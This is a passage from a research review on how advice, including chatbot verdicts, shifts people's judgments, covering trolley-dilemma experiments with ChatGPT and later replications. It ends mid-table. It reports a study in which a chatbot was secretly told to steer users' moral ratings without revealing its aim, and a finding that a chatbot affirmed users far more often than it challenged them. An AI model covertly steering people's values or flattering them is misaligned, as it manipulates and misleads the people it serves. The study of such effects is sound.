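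Ordinary forgetting also explains some of the error, since few people remember a survey answer for two months. But both groups had the same time to forget, and their errors differed in size. Readers of a supporting text recalled their first answer as about 0.4 points milder than it was, while readers of an opposing text were wrong by about 1.3 points. Students who had understood or remembered the text better were no more accurate about their former beliefs.

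One explanation, which Ross proposed in 1989, is that people rebuild an old attitude more than they retrieve it. They start from what they think now and consider whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume that their opinions are stable, they conclude that they have always thought roughly what they think today. Wolfe and Williams add that some students may have had little to retrieve, because they may have formed their first belief only when they answered the survey, and the text they had just read was much fresher in their minds.

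### Other people's influence, seen in others

A person can remember her starting point perfectly and still be wrong about what caused the change. Nolan and colleagues tested whether people notice how much the behaviour of others affects them. In a telephone survey, 810 Californians said how often they tried to save energy and rated the importance of four reasons for doing so on a scale from 1 to 4. They also answered questions about their beliefs, such as how much money they would save by using less energy and how often their neighbours tried to save energy.

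| Reason | Stated importance | Correlation of the related belief with saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| Benefiting society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| Saving money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

Respondents ranked other people's behaviour last among their reasons for saving energy, but their beliefs about their neighbours' efforts best predicted the efforts they reported making themselves. This doesn't prove influence, because people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too. The questions about the two were also worded almost identically, which tends to raise a correlation. And the reason ranked last still scored 2.93, close to "very important", so respondents hardly denied the influence of others.

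The second study by Nolan and colleagues was an experiment, so it avoids the problem of people projecting their habits onto their neighbours. According to the slides *The Constructive Destructive and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, households in San Marcos, California, received messages on their doors for four weeks. The messages mentioned the environment, money, social responsibility or what other residents did, or simply gave information. The researchers interviewed residents and also read their electricity meters, which makes this much better evidence than the survey. Households that learned what others did used the least electricity, yet residents rated this message as the least motivating.

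Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, asked whether people see conformity more readily in others than in themselves. In the first of five studies, 44 Princeton students read about 16 forms of social influence, including the effect of the media on political views and of other drivers on one's speed. They rated how much each affected them compared with the average Princeton student, where 4 meant "the same" and lower numbers meant less. The mean rating was 3.69. The gap is small, and it doesn't show whether the students underestimated the influence on themselves or overestimated it on others.

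Pronin and colleagues explain the gap partly by what they call an introspection illusion. When people ask whether they have conformed, they look for a conscious thought like "I want this because my friends have it", and if they find none, they conclude that they haven't. When they judge someone else, they look at behaviour, such as a man buying the same car as his coworkers. Much social influence leaves no conscious thought, so introspection tends to miss it. The later studies supported this explanation, since participants gave introspective evidence more weight, relative to behaviour, when they judged themselves than when they judged others.

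They also cite a 2003 experiment by Cohen that is closer to advice. People's support for domestic policies depended heavily on the position their party supposedly took. Participants recognised that this would sway the average Democrat or Republican but denied that it had swayed them.

### Whether people are hiding the influence, and whether they ever exaggerate it

People may know that someone influenced them and not want to admit it. This is a serious problem for some of the older evidence. In Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, people in a dark room judged how far a point of light had moved, and their answers converged on those of their group. Most later denied the influence and claimed to have formed an opinion before hearing anyone else. In Latané and Darley's experiments on emergencies, bystanders said that the presence of others had nothing to do with their failure to help, but most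 people would find it uncomfortable to tell an experimenter that it did.

Pronin and colleagues tested for this. Four judges rated each of the 16 influences for how desirable it was and how consciously it worked. Students denied undesirable influences more, which suggests that they wanted to look good, at least to themselves. But they also denied less conscious influences more. The two effects were independent and about equally large, though both were only modestly significant, so they may differ in size.

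A wish to appear consistent is a weaker explanation of the memory errors. Goethals and Reckman reminded their students that the experimenters had the original answers and would check them, so a student who lied could expect to be caught. Wolfe and Williams report that in their later research it made no difference whether people gave their current belief or recalled their old one first, so people weren't just matching an answer they had written a minute earlier. A wish to seem consistent to themselves may still distort what they remember, but then they really don't know how far they have moved.

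A different objection is that people sometimes overestimate an influence. Twyman, Harries and Harvey (2006), in *Learning to Use and Assess Advice about Risk*, mention research on doctors who believed their treatment decisions were affected by factors that had no effect, and who asked for information they never used. Nisbett and Wilson had similar cases. In one, readers thought certain passages of a novel had increased its emotional impact on them, but people who read it without those passages found it just as moving.

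People also misjudge how much their opinions have changed. In studies of polarisation, participants given arguments on both sides of a controversial issue often report that their views have become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams point out that researchers usually don't find this change when they compare ratings from before and after. Conway and Ross reported in 1984 that people who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so credited the course with an improvement that didn't show in their grades.

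These results show that people don't always underestimate how much something has influenced them. They fit the view that people's reports of influence follow their theories about what affects them. Doctors think they ought to consider many factors, and students expect a course to help. People who believe they formed their moral or political views themselves will expect others to have had little influence on them. So whether someone underestimates the effect of advice probably depends on whether she thinks such an advisor could or should have swayed her.

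### What it takes to undo an influence

Misjudging an influence matters most when people want to remove it. Wilson and Brekke set out what removing it requires in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), where "contamination" means an influence on a judgment that the person doesn't want.

Suppose a manager rates a job candidate after a colleague has praised him. She then learns that the candidate is the colleague's old friend, and she would like her rating to be what it would have been without the praise. On Wilson and Brekke's account, she has to get through four steps:

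1. She must notice that the praise affected her rating. If she thinks she liked the candidate anyway, she will leave the rating alone.
2. She must want to remove the effect. She might notice it and decide that a friend's opinion is still worth something.
3. She must know its direction and size. If she thinks the praise raised her rating by less than it did, she will correct too little. If she overestimates its effect, she will correct too much and treat the candidate unfairly.
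4. She must be able to adjust. She may be short of time, or may have already made the offer, or may be unable to see the candidate as she did before.

Advice differs from most contamination because the advisee usually wants it to affect her, so the process tends to stop at the second step. That is fine when the advice is good, but if she later finds a reason to distrust the advisor, she has to estimate an effect she had no reason to track.

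In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues tested whether warning people about anchoring helps them avoid it. Participants paid attention to an arbitrary number, such as an identification number, and then estimated an unrelated quantity. Those with higher numbers tended to give higher estimates. The researchers warned some participants that a number in their head could affect their answers and asked them not to let this happen, but these participants still found the effect hard to avoid.

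The four steps may explain why. A warning tells people about an influence and gives them a motive to resist it, but they still have to guess how much it has affected them. Someone who doesn't feel influenced by the number will probably see no need to correct for it. The experiments are an imperfect guide to advice, because an arbitrary number comes with no reasons that a person could examine and reject. But reasons may be harder to put aside than a number, since a person who accepts them may come to regard them as her own.

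### Using advice too little and noticing it too little

A person can give advice too little weight and also underestimate how much it moved them. Suppose the manager would have rated the candidate 40 out of 100 without help. Her colleague, who this time is honest and as good a judge as she is, rates him 80. The best weight for the colleague's rating is 50%. She gives it 35% but believes she gave it 10%.

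| | Weight | Points moved | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 20 | She should rate the candidate 60 |
| Actual | 35% | 14 | She rates him 54 |
| Believed | 10% | 4 | She thinks she would have said 50 by herself |

She discounted the advice by moving 6 points less than she should have. She also underestimated its influence, noticing only 4 of the 14 points it moved her.

People can just as easily underestimate the influence of advice they rely on too much. Suppose the colleague is a much poorer judge, so the best weight for accuracy is 20%. If the manager still gives the advice 35% and believes she gave it 10%, she now relies on it too much, but she underestimates its influence by the same amount as before.

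Her mistaken belief can do harm when she tries to correct her rating. If she learns that the advice deserved a weight of 50% and thinks she has given it only 10%, she will add another 40%, or 16 points. That takes her to 70, an actual weight of 75%, which is further from the best rating than she was before the correction. If she learns instead that the advice was worthless, she will subtract 4 points, which takes her to 50. The advice will still have a weight of 25%, but she will believe she has removed its influence entirely.

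In the usual judge–advisor design, people record their first estimate, so they are unlikely to misremember it. A manager who wrote down 40 a few minutes earlier can see that she moved 14 points. She could still attribute 10 of those points to having thought harder about the candidate, and some people do change their estimates when they think again. To find out whether she is wrong, researchers would need a control group that reconsiders without advice. Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down a first opinion, so they can misremember it as well as misjudge what changed it.

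The two errors may share a cause. Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because their own reasons come to mind more easily. If so, the same reasons will come to mind when they ask themselves what changed their view, and they will tend to overlook the advisor. People who discount advice heavily would then be especially likely to underestimate the influence of the advice they do take. To test this, researchers would have to measure the best, actual and believed weights of advice in the same people.

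## How far do chatbot verdicts move moral judgments?

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they used these contradictory answers to test whether a chatbot's verdict changes what people think is right.

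### The experiment of December 2022

The researchers kept six answers, three on each side. A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each one of two stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge dilemma, someone can push a large stranger from a bridge onto the track, which will kill him but stop the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

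Participants read a screenshot of a question to ChatGPT and its answer before they judged the case. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same text attributed to a moral advisor. The experiment had 24 conditions: two dilemmas, two sources, two directions of advice and three versions of each. ChatGPT had answered the general question of whether to sacrifice one life to save five, so participants had to apply its verdict to the switch or the bridge themselves.

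After giving their judgment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had announced in advance that they would analyse only people who answered both correctly. That left 767 people, or 41% of those recruited.

In the bridge dilemma, 63% of those whom ChatGPT advised to sacrifice the stranger thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those whom it advised against it, so the majority view depended on the advice. When the same answers were attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma, but the statistical evidence was weaker. ChatGPT's effect was about 3.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), compared with 5.4 times in the bridge dilemma.

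### The follow-up of May 2023

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a second experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They used only the bridge dilemma, because the advice had moved judgments strongly there. They reused one of the old answers for the sacrifice and one against it, each with a sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. They then made a second version of each by deleting the argument. This time 1,269 people passed the two checks.

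The results with an argument closely matched the 2022 results, and removing the argument made no detectable difference. The table shows the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger. The last column gives the difference between the two shares as a fraction of 1.

| Experiment | Named source | Argument | Advised to sacrifice | Advised not to | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
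| December 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 0.38 |
| December 2022 | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 0.55 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 0.43 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 0.54 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 0.57 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 0.59 |

By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the second experiment, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides. The two experiments are therefore a poor guide to what chatbots now tell people about the problem, but they are still evidence of how people respond to a chatbot's verdict.

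### From percentages to a weight

Krügel and colleagues couldn't calculate a weight of advice because participants didn't give a first judgment. The gap between groups that received opposite advice provides a rough substitute, called the implied weight here. The implied weights and the other calculations below based on the published percentages are not the researchers' own.

Score a judgment as 1 if the person endorses pushing and 0 if not. Let b be the share of people who would endorse pushing without any advice, and w the weight they give the verdict. The ordinary weighting formula then gives

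share endorsing after advice to push = (1 − w) × b + w

share endorsing after advice not to push = (1 − w) × b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w, whatever b is. For ChatGPT in 2022, w = 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38. The same result would follow if 38 people in every 100 adopted whichever verdict they were given and the other 62 answered as they would have anyway.

The three figures for ChatGPT (0.38, 0.43 and 0.54) fall between the 0.27 for Yaniv's students and the 0.55 that Bailey and colleagues found for subjective or uncertain questions. That is a lot of influence for a new chatbot to have over a judgment about killing, but it isn't unusual for advice.

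The calculation assumes that the groups would have judged alike without advice, which random assignment makes likely as long as the researchers exclude no participants. It also assumes that people give equal weight to advice for and against pushing, and that each person either adopts the verdict or ignores it.

The last assumption matters a lot. Suppose instead that people's opinions are spread evenly from 0 (certainly wrong to push) to 100 (certainly right), that they say "right" if they end above 50, and that everyone gives the verdict a weight of 0.3. Someone who starts at x and hears that pushing is right ends at 0.7x + 30, which is above 50 if x is above about 28.6, so 71.4% endorse pushing. Someone who hears that it is wrong ends at 0.7x, which is above 50 only if x is above about 71.4, so 28.6% endorse it. The gap is about 43 points, the same as in the 2023 experiment with an argument,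 even though everyone gave the verdict a weight of only 0.3.

In this version, the gap equals w ÷ (1 − w) when w is below one half. A weight of about 0.28 would produce the 38-point gap and a weight of 0.35 the 54-point gap. Participants could therefore have discounted ChatGPT about as heavily as Yaniv's students discounted one another and still produced Krügel and colleagues' results. If most people held firm views at either end of the scale, the same gap would require a larger weight. Without ratings from before and after the advice, the percentages can't show which version is closer to the truth.

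### Advice before any judgment

Because participants read the advice first, nobody knows which of them changed their minds. Many may have had no view until then, although Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), said that a significant number "change their position" after reading ChatGPT's arguments. The study assigned the advice at random, so the gap between groups still shows that the advice made a difference, but it combines people who gave up a view with people who formed one while reading the advice. Participants in a judge–advisor experiment all commit to a first estimate before they see any advice, so the implied weight is probably higher than such an experiment would have found.

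A later experiment did record first judgments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan (56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over) to rate the sacrifice in both dilemmas from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, argued for the opposite answer from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the case again. This time, 32% crossed to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. The rates were somewhat higher among the older participants, most of whom had never used a chatbot.

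Every participant heard the opposite of their own view, so the share who reversed is the nearest equivalent to the implied weight, and 37% is very close to 38 points. The match is partly luck, because some people would have given a different answer the second time anyway, and no group reconsidered the dilemmas without a counterargument to show how many. Reading an argument aloud after an experimenter has brought up your earlier answer may also create some pressure to give way.

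Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates with the 20–30% weight that people usually give to advice, but these are different quantities. On a six-point scale, moving from 3 to 4 reverses a judgment, while moving from 1 to 3 is twice as large a change but does not reverse it.

### No group without advice

We can calculate the implied weight without a group that received no advice, but we need such a group to tell which verdict moved people's judgments. If people gave both verdicts equal weight, the formula implies that 0.25 ÷ 0.62, or 40%, would have endorsed pushing without advice. That is believable, but the share was lower in other samples. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, 27% endorsed pushing before they heard from ChatGPT.

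If 25% of the Americans would have endorsed pushing without any advice, then ChatGPT's advice against pushing changed nothing, because 25% endorsed pushing after reading it. The whole effect would have come from the advice in favour, which would have persuaded 38 of the 75 people in every 100 who would otherwise have refused. The 0.38 would then be a weighted average of about one half for the verdict in favour and zero for the verdict against.

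In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation covering four experiments, Wolff (2026) found a lopsided effect in the other direction. In the first experiment, participants received advice from an AI or a human on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Deontological advice, which appeals to duties and prohibitions such as the one against killing, reliably made participants more likely to choose what it recommended. Utilitarian advice, which appeals to the best overall outcome, had little effect. Both Wolff's results and Krügel and colleagues' percentages can be right, since Wolff's cover many cases and Krügel and colleagues' only one, but together they cast doubt on the assumption of equal weights.

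Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the original experiment in Japan with advice written by GPT-4. The study added a separate survey of 111 people who received no advice, of whom 50.5% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 22.5% in the bridge dilemma. The main experiment had 1,814 participants across sixteen conditions and four kinds of decision. Advice moved answers in both directions in the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma.

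Ikeda says the study revealed the bridge result only because it included a group that got no advice. That can't be the whole explanation, since Krügel and colleagues found their 38-point gap by comparing two groups that got advice, and Ikeda had such groups too. With roughly 113 people in each group, Ikeda's test statistic is too small for any two groups to have differed by more than about 15 points. Ikeda's study therefore failed to replicate the strongest of the original findings.

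The reason is unclear. Ikeda suggests that Japanese participants may be especially hard to talk out of their aversion to pushing someone off a bridge, but Tamura and colleagues' participants were also Japanese, and more than a third of them reversed their judgment of that very case. However, the counterarguments in that study were more elaborate, and participants had to read them aloud. Some of Ikeda's participants may also have barely read the advice, since Ikeda doesn't mention excluding anyone, but inattention should also have weakened the effect in the switch dilemma, where it was clear.

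### Exclusions after the advice

Krügel and colleagues dropped 59% of their recruits in the first experiment. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the questionnaire, which put the two checks after the advice and the judgment. The implied weight is therefore an estimate for people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They may be the right group to study, because someone who asks a chatbot her own question will usually read the answer, but they don't represent the average recruit. If the advice had no effect on the people who failed the checks, and equal shares of each group passed, the gap among all 1,851 recruits would have been about 16 points (0.41 × 38).

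A more serious problem is that people who disagree with advice may be worse at remembering it, or may recall it as agreeing with them. Suppose two groups of 100 get opposite advice, the advice influences nobody, and 40 people in each group endorse pushing. Suppose also that everyone who agrees with the advice passes the checks, but only half of those who disagree do.

| | Endorse pushing and pass | Reject pushing and pass | Share endorsing among those kept |
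|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to push | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Advised not to push | 20 | 60 | 25% |

The exclusions alone have created a 32-point gap. Announcing them in advance stops researchers from choosing a filter that suits their hypothesis, but it doesn't remove this bias.

Nobody has shown that the bias was nearly this large in the real experiments. In the 2023 data, passing the checks may have depended on the advice, because 681 of the people who passed had read advice to push and only 588 had read advice against it. If the researchers assigned people evenly, a split that uneven would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The simplest remedy would be to report the judgments of everyone who saw the advice. Tamura and colleagues' results suggest that a large effect can remain without excluding people who fail such checks, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because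 they had no comparison group.

### A rare and extreme case

Few people ever have to decide whether to kill a stranger, and it is hard to say whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. People may lean on advice because they have never thought about such a case, or resist it because the idea of pushing someone to his death repels them. The 2023 experiment does make the overall results look more dramatic, because Krügel and colleagues chose the bridge dilemma, the one of two dilemmas in which advice had already had more effect. Most of the percentages that people might quote from the two studies therefore come from that dilemma.

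Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, object that people are unlikely to ask a chatbot about sacrificial dilemmas, and that reading a ready-made answer isn't much like using a chatbot. They tested everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, such as whether to offer one's partner the last slice of pizza, and found that advice from a language model persuaded people there too. In Wolff's second experiment, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice shifted decisions. The influence therefore isn't limited to sacrificial dilemmas. But the 38-point figure comes from one dilemma and one kind of sample, and these experiments don't justify applying it to the pizza or to a promise about a laptop.

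### Conversations designed to change a judgment

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested real conversations, in which, unlike with a written verdict, users can object and the chatbot can reply. They also checked whether the effect lasted. The 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

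After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot running Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In four of the eight rounds, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four, they discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

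| Conversation | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The sample for stricter views is small because many participants never gave a rating below 5. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently than ratings of immorality.

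The chatbot never gave a number, so these shifts can't be converted into exact weights. If it was aiming for the end of the scale, participants moved about 8% of the way towards leniency and 22% of the way towards strictness. Both figures are well below the implied weights in the trolley experiments, but this assumed target makes them too low, because the researchers told the chatbot to seek only modest changes. They also told it to use questions and comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing, so participants experienced something closer to a leading interview than a moral verdict.

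Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes after the first session were small enough to be due to chance. It is safer to say that the initial changes in ratings lasted.

Even this result needs some care, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there by themselves. Teng and colleagues checked for drift by looking separately at high and low ratings in the comparison condition, where the conversations were harmless. Neither group changed significantly within the session, which is good evidence that drift didn't cause the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the comparison condition fell, while those that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But it also means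 that the gap between the conditions narrowed, so the chatbot accounts for less of the lenient shift after two weeks than the table suggests.

Another limitation is that the comparison group chatted about pets, which gave them no reason to reconsider the case of the teacher and the ruler. Five minutes of reflection alone might have softened some extreme ratings. Separating the chatbot's influence from the effect of reflection would require a third group that discussed the same scenario with a chatbot not set up to steer ratings toward a target.

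Most chatbots aren't instructed to change users' moral ratings, so Teng and colleagues' results are mainly evidence of what an operator could do on purpose. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the newer ChatGPT-5.5, which was given no such instruction, had no detectable effect on donations.

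## Does it matter whether users form their own judgment first?

Krügel and colleagues' participants saw ChatGPT's advice before they gave any judgment of their own, while Yaniv's students gave theirs first. This difference may explain some of ChatGPT's influence. If people discount advice to protect an opinion they already hold, they don't have that reason to discount it when they ask before forming one.

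It would take only a few such people to make a large difference. Suppose that everyone with an opinion gives the verdict a weight of 0.27, as Yaniv's students did on average, and that everyone without one adopts the verdict completely. If p is the share of people without an opinion, the average weight is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.27 = 0.27 + 0.73p

The implied weight in the first bridge experiment was 0.38. To produce that average, p would have to be about 0.15, meaning that 15 in every 100 people were undecided, and the other 85 could discount ChatGPT as heavily as the students discounted one another. The highest implied weight for ChatGPT, 0.54, would require 37 undecided people in every 100.

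One objection is that people may form moral opinions too quickly for any advice to come first. Wolff draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that moral judgments arise rapidly from intuition and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If so, most people have a view about pushing a stranger off a bridge as soon as they read about it, whether or not a researcher records it. Stating the view could still matter, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to contradict it. The experiments below recorded stated opinions, so they can't easily separate any effect of having an opinion from any effect of stating it.

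### People who know that advice is coming

A user who plans to ask a chatbot may not bother to think hard first. The same could be true of participants in judge–advisor experiments, who usually know they will receive advice and can revise their answer.

Psychologists have run five experiments on whether expecting advice changes how much weight people give it, using factual estimates such as the carbon footprint of a product or the number of objects in a pile. Participants always gave a first estimate before seeing advice, but they didn't always expect advice. In three experiments, including one with 1,111 participants, each person's expectation stayed the same throughout and made no reliable difference to the weight they gave the advice. In the other two, the stated chance of receiving advice switched between 80% and 20% from question to question. When people thought advice was likely, they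 gave it about 5 percentage points more weight in one experiment and about 2 in the other. Expecting advice had no consistent effect on the first estimates themselves.

This research suggests that people who form an opinion while expecting advice discount the advice almost as much as people who don't expect any. But the experimenters required a first estimate, and a chatbot user can skip that step. Wolff cites the research as evidence that advice gets less weight after a decision than before one, but it can't show that, because the advice always came after the first estimate.

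### Everyday dilemmas judged before and after advice

In the second of their three studies, Landes and colleagues asked 490 people in the UK to judge an everyday dilemma twice. Some considered whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle, and others a case about a used car. They answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option), and also judged five other dilemmas so that the one being studied didn't stand out.

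Participants then tried out "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to give useful advice and the other to give advice that only looked useful. When a participant asked the second version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, everyone saw the original dilemma again with a passage of sensible advice for one side or the other, supposedly from AdviceAI. These are the average shifts, calculated from the coefficients that Landes and colleagues report:

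| Version of AdviceAI | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after selfish advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

If the two passages stood for opposite ends of the slider, they were 100 points apart, so the gap of 23.8 implies a weight of about 0.24, close to the 0.27 for Yaniv's students. The weight would be higher if participants took the advice to be less extreme. For example, verdicts at −40 and 40 would give a weight of about 0.30. The difference between the useful and useless versions was small enough to be due to chance, although participants rated the useless one as much less trustworthy.

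Selfish advice from the useful version moved people almost three times as far as altruistic advice (17.6 points versus 6.2), but they may have given both the same weight. In Landes and colleagues' next study, which had a similar first question, participants started at about 25 on average, 25 points from the altruistic end and 75 from the selfish end. If people started at the same point in this study, each shift covered about a quarter of the distance to the end the advice favored.

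Both groups judged the dilemma twice, so reconsidering it can't explain the gap between them. The researchers could also use the first judgments to adjust for a difference of about 6 points that existed before anyone in the useful condition saw the advice. The study is therefore good evidence that people who have stated an opinion give a chatbot's verdict some weight, though well under half. It doesn't show whether they would have given the verdict more weight without stating an opinion first, because everyone stated one.

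### Choices that people had to reverse

In Wolff's fourth study, 356 people recruited through the University of Regensburg in Germany each made a choice in four dilemmas. Two were the bridge and switch cases, and the others were about helping a neighbour and giving money to a homeless man. After each choice, participants read two sentences of advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant, whose supposed portrait appeared beside the advice. They then indicated on a slider whether they would make the same choice again.

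When the advice opposed their first choice, participants switched to the recommended option in 13.1% of cases (36 of 275) if the advice came from ChatGPT and 16.7% (49 of 294) if it came from a person. This difference could easily be due to chance. The table combines the results for both advisors and includes only opposing advice.

| Dilemma | Followed altruistic or duty-based advice | Followed selfish or utilitarian advice | Overall |
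|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 of 31 (32%) | 5 of 103 (5%) | 11% |
| Switch | 7 of 52 (13%) | 12 of 91 (13%) | 13% |
| Helping a neighbour | 17 of 48 (35%) | 11 of 97 (11%) | 19% |
| Giving to a homeless man | 14 of 57 (25%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 16% |

A third of the people who had chosen to push the stranger changed their minds, compared with almost none of those who had refused. Wolff's explanation is that advice consistent with social norms gives people a respectable reason to abandon an unpopular choice.

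The smaller number of people who made the unpopular choice may also matter. Suppose 20 of 134 participants have no real view and choose at random, so that 10 end up on each side. They would make up 10 of the 31 who chose to push, but only 10 of the 103 who refused. Those who chose to push would then change their answers more often even if the advice worked equally well in both directions. This would fit the idea that a real opinion protects people from influence, since most reversals would come from people without one. But nobody measured how firmly participants held their first choices.

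Wolff also reports differences of roughly 35 to 45 points on the slider between people who received opposite advice, and interprets them as shifts towards the advice. But this analysis covers only cases in which the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who received selfish advice had first chosen the altruistic option, and vice versa. The differences mainly reflect these first choices, and the averages remained on the side of the first choice.

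The reversal rates are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of advice, because nobody reconsidered a dilemma without receiving advice. Participants whose advice agreed with their initial choice provide a partial comparison. In Wolff's model of the everyday dilemmas, an estimated 3% of these participants who first chose altruistically and 7% of those who first chose selfishly still changed their answers. Asking people whether they would make "the same decision again" may also have encouraged them to be consistent.

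### Cadets who received opposite recommendations

Participants stuck less firmly to their stated opinions in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, the cadets trained with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and assess threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered a wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse.

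After the cadets gave a first answer, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by the robot. The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 of them returned to their first answer.

The cadets seem to have followed the latest advice more than they defended their first opinions. Every change after the second recommendation was towards protecting civilians, and about a third of all the cadets finished further in that direction than they had begun. One cadet did explain a final choice with "This was my original answer." But most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so following the second recommendation would have returned many of them to their original view anyway.

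To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to reverse the order of the recommendations for half the cadets and include a group that answered three times without advice. The 48% who moved after the first recommendation can't be compared with Wolff's reversal rates, because moving one step on a five-point scale counted as a change.

### A live conversation about real money

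The participants in these three studies read advice that researchers had prepared. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people used a live text chat to discuss how much of a lottery prize to give to charity. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as advisors. The others knew that the researchers would carry out their decision if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant stated a non-binding intention beforehand.

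Average donations were £4.60 lower after chatbot advice than without it. The uncertainty extends from roughly a £10 reduction to a £1 increase, so the difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. Averages can also hide changes in both directions, and five people in the two advice groups changed their planned donation by more than £50.

First intentions strongly predicted final donations. The reported test statistic is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.83 once the type of advisor is taken into account. So people mostly did what they had said they would do, even though those who talked to the chatbot thought highly of it:

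| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Average rating for rationality | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| "How convincing was the advice?" | 5.01 | 3.45 |
| "How much did the advice change your mind?" | 2.92 | 2.43 |
| Average rating for agreeing with and reassuring the advisee | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Conversations in which the advisor affirmed the advisee's actions | 87% | 47% |
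| Conversations in which the advisor challenged them | 0% | 3% |

Higher ratings mean more of the quality in question. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify the conversations in the last two rows.

People stated an intention and then stuck to it, as the first-judgment hypothesis predicts, but the chatbot gave them little reason to change their minds. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave the whole amount to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it named an amount 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective. Users can therefore keep their first opinion without discounting the advice, because the opinion has already changed it.

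The comparison with the control group has another weakness, because people who received no advice made their final decision without stating an intention first. If stating an intention affects generosity, the comparison mixes that effect with the effect of the advice. The experiment can show how closely people with a first intention stick to it, but not what they would have done without one.

### Comparing people with and without a first judgment

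Across studies, the influence of advice doesn't consistently fall when people judge first.

| Study | Cases | Judged first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2022 | Bridge | No | 38-point gap between opposite verdicts |
| Ikeda | Bridge | No | No detectable effect |
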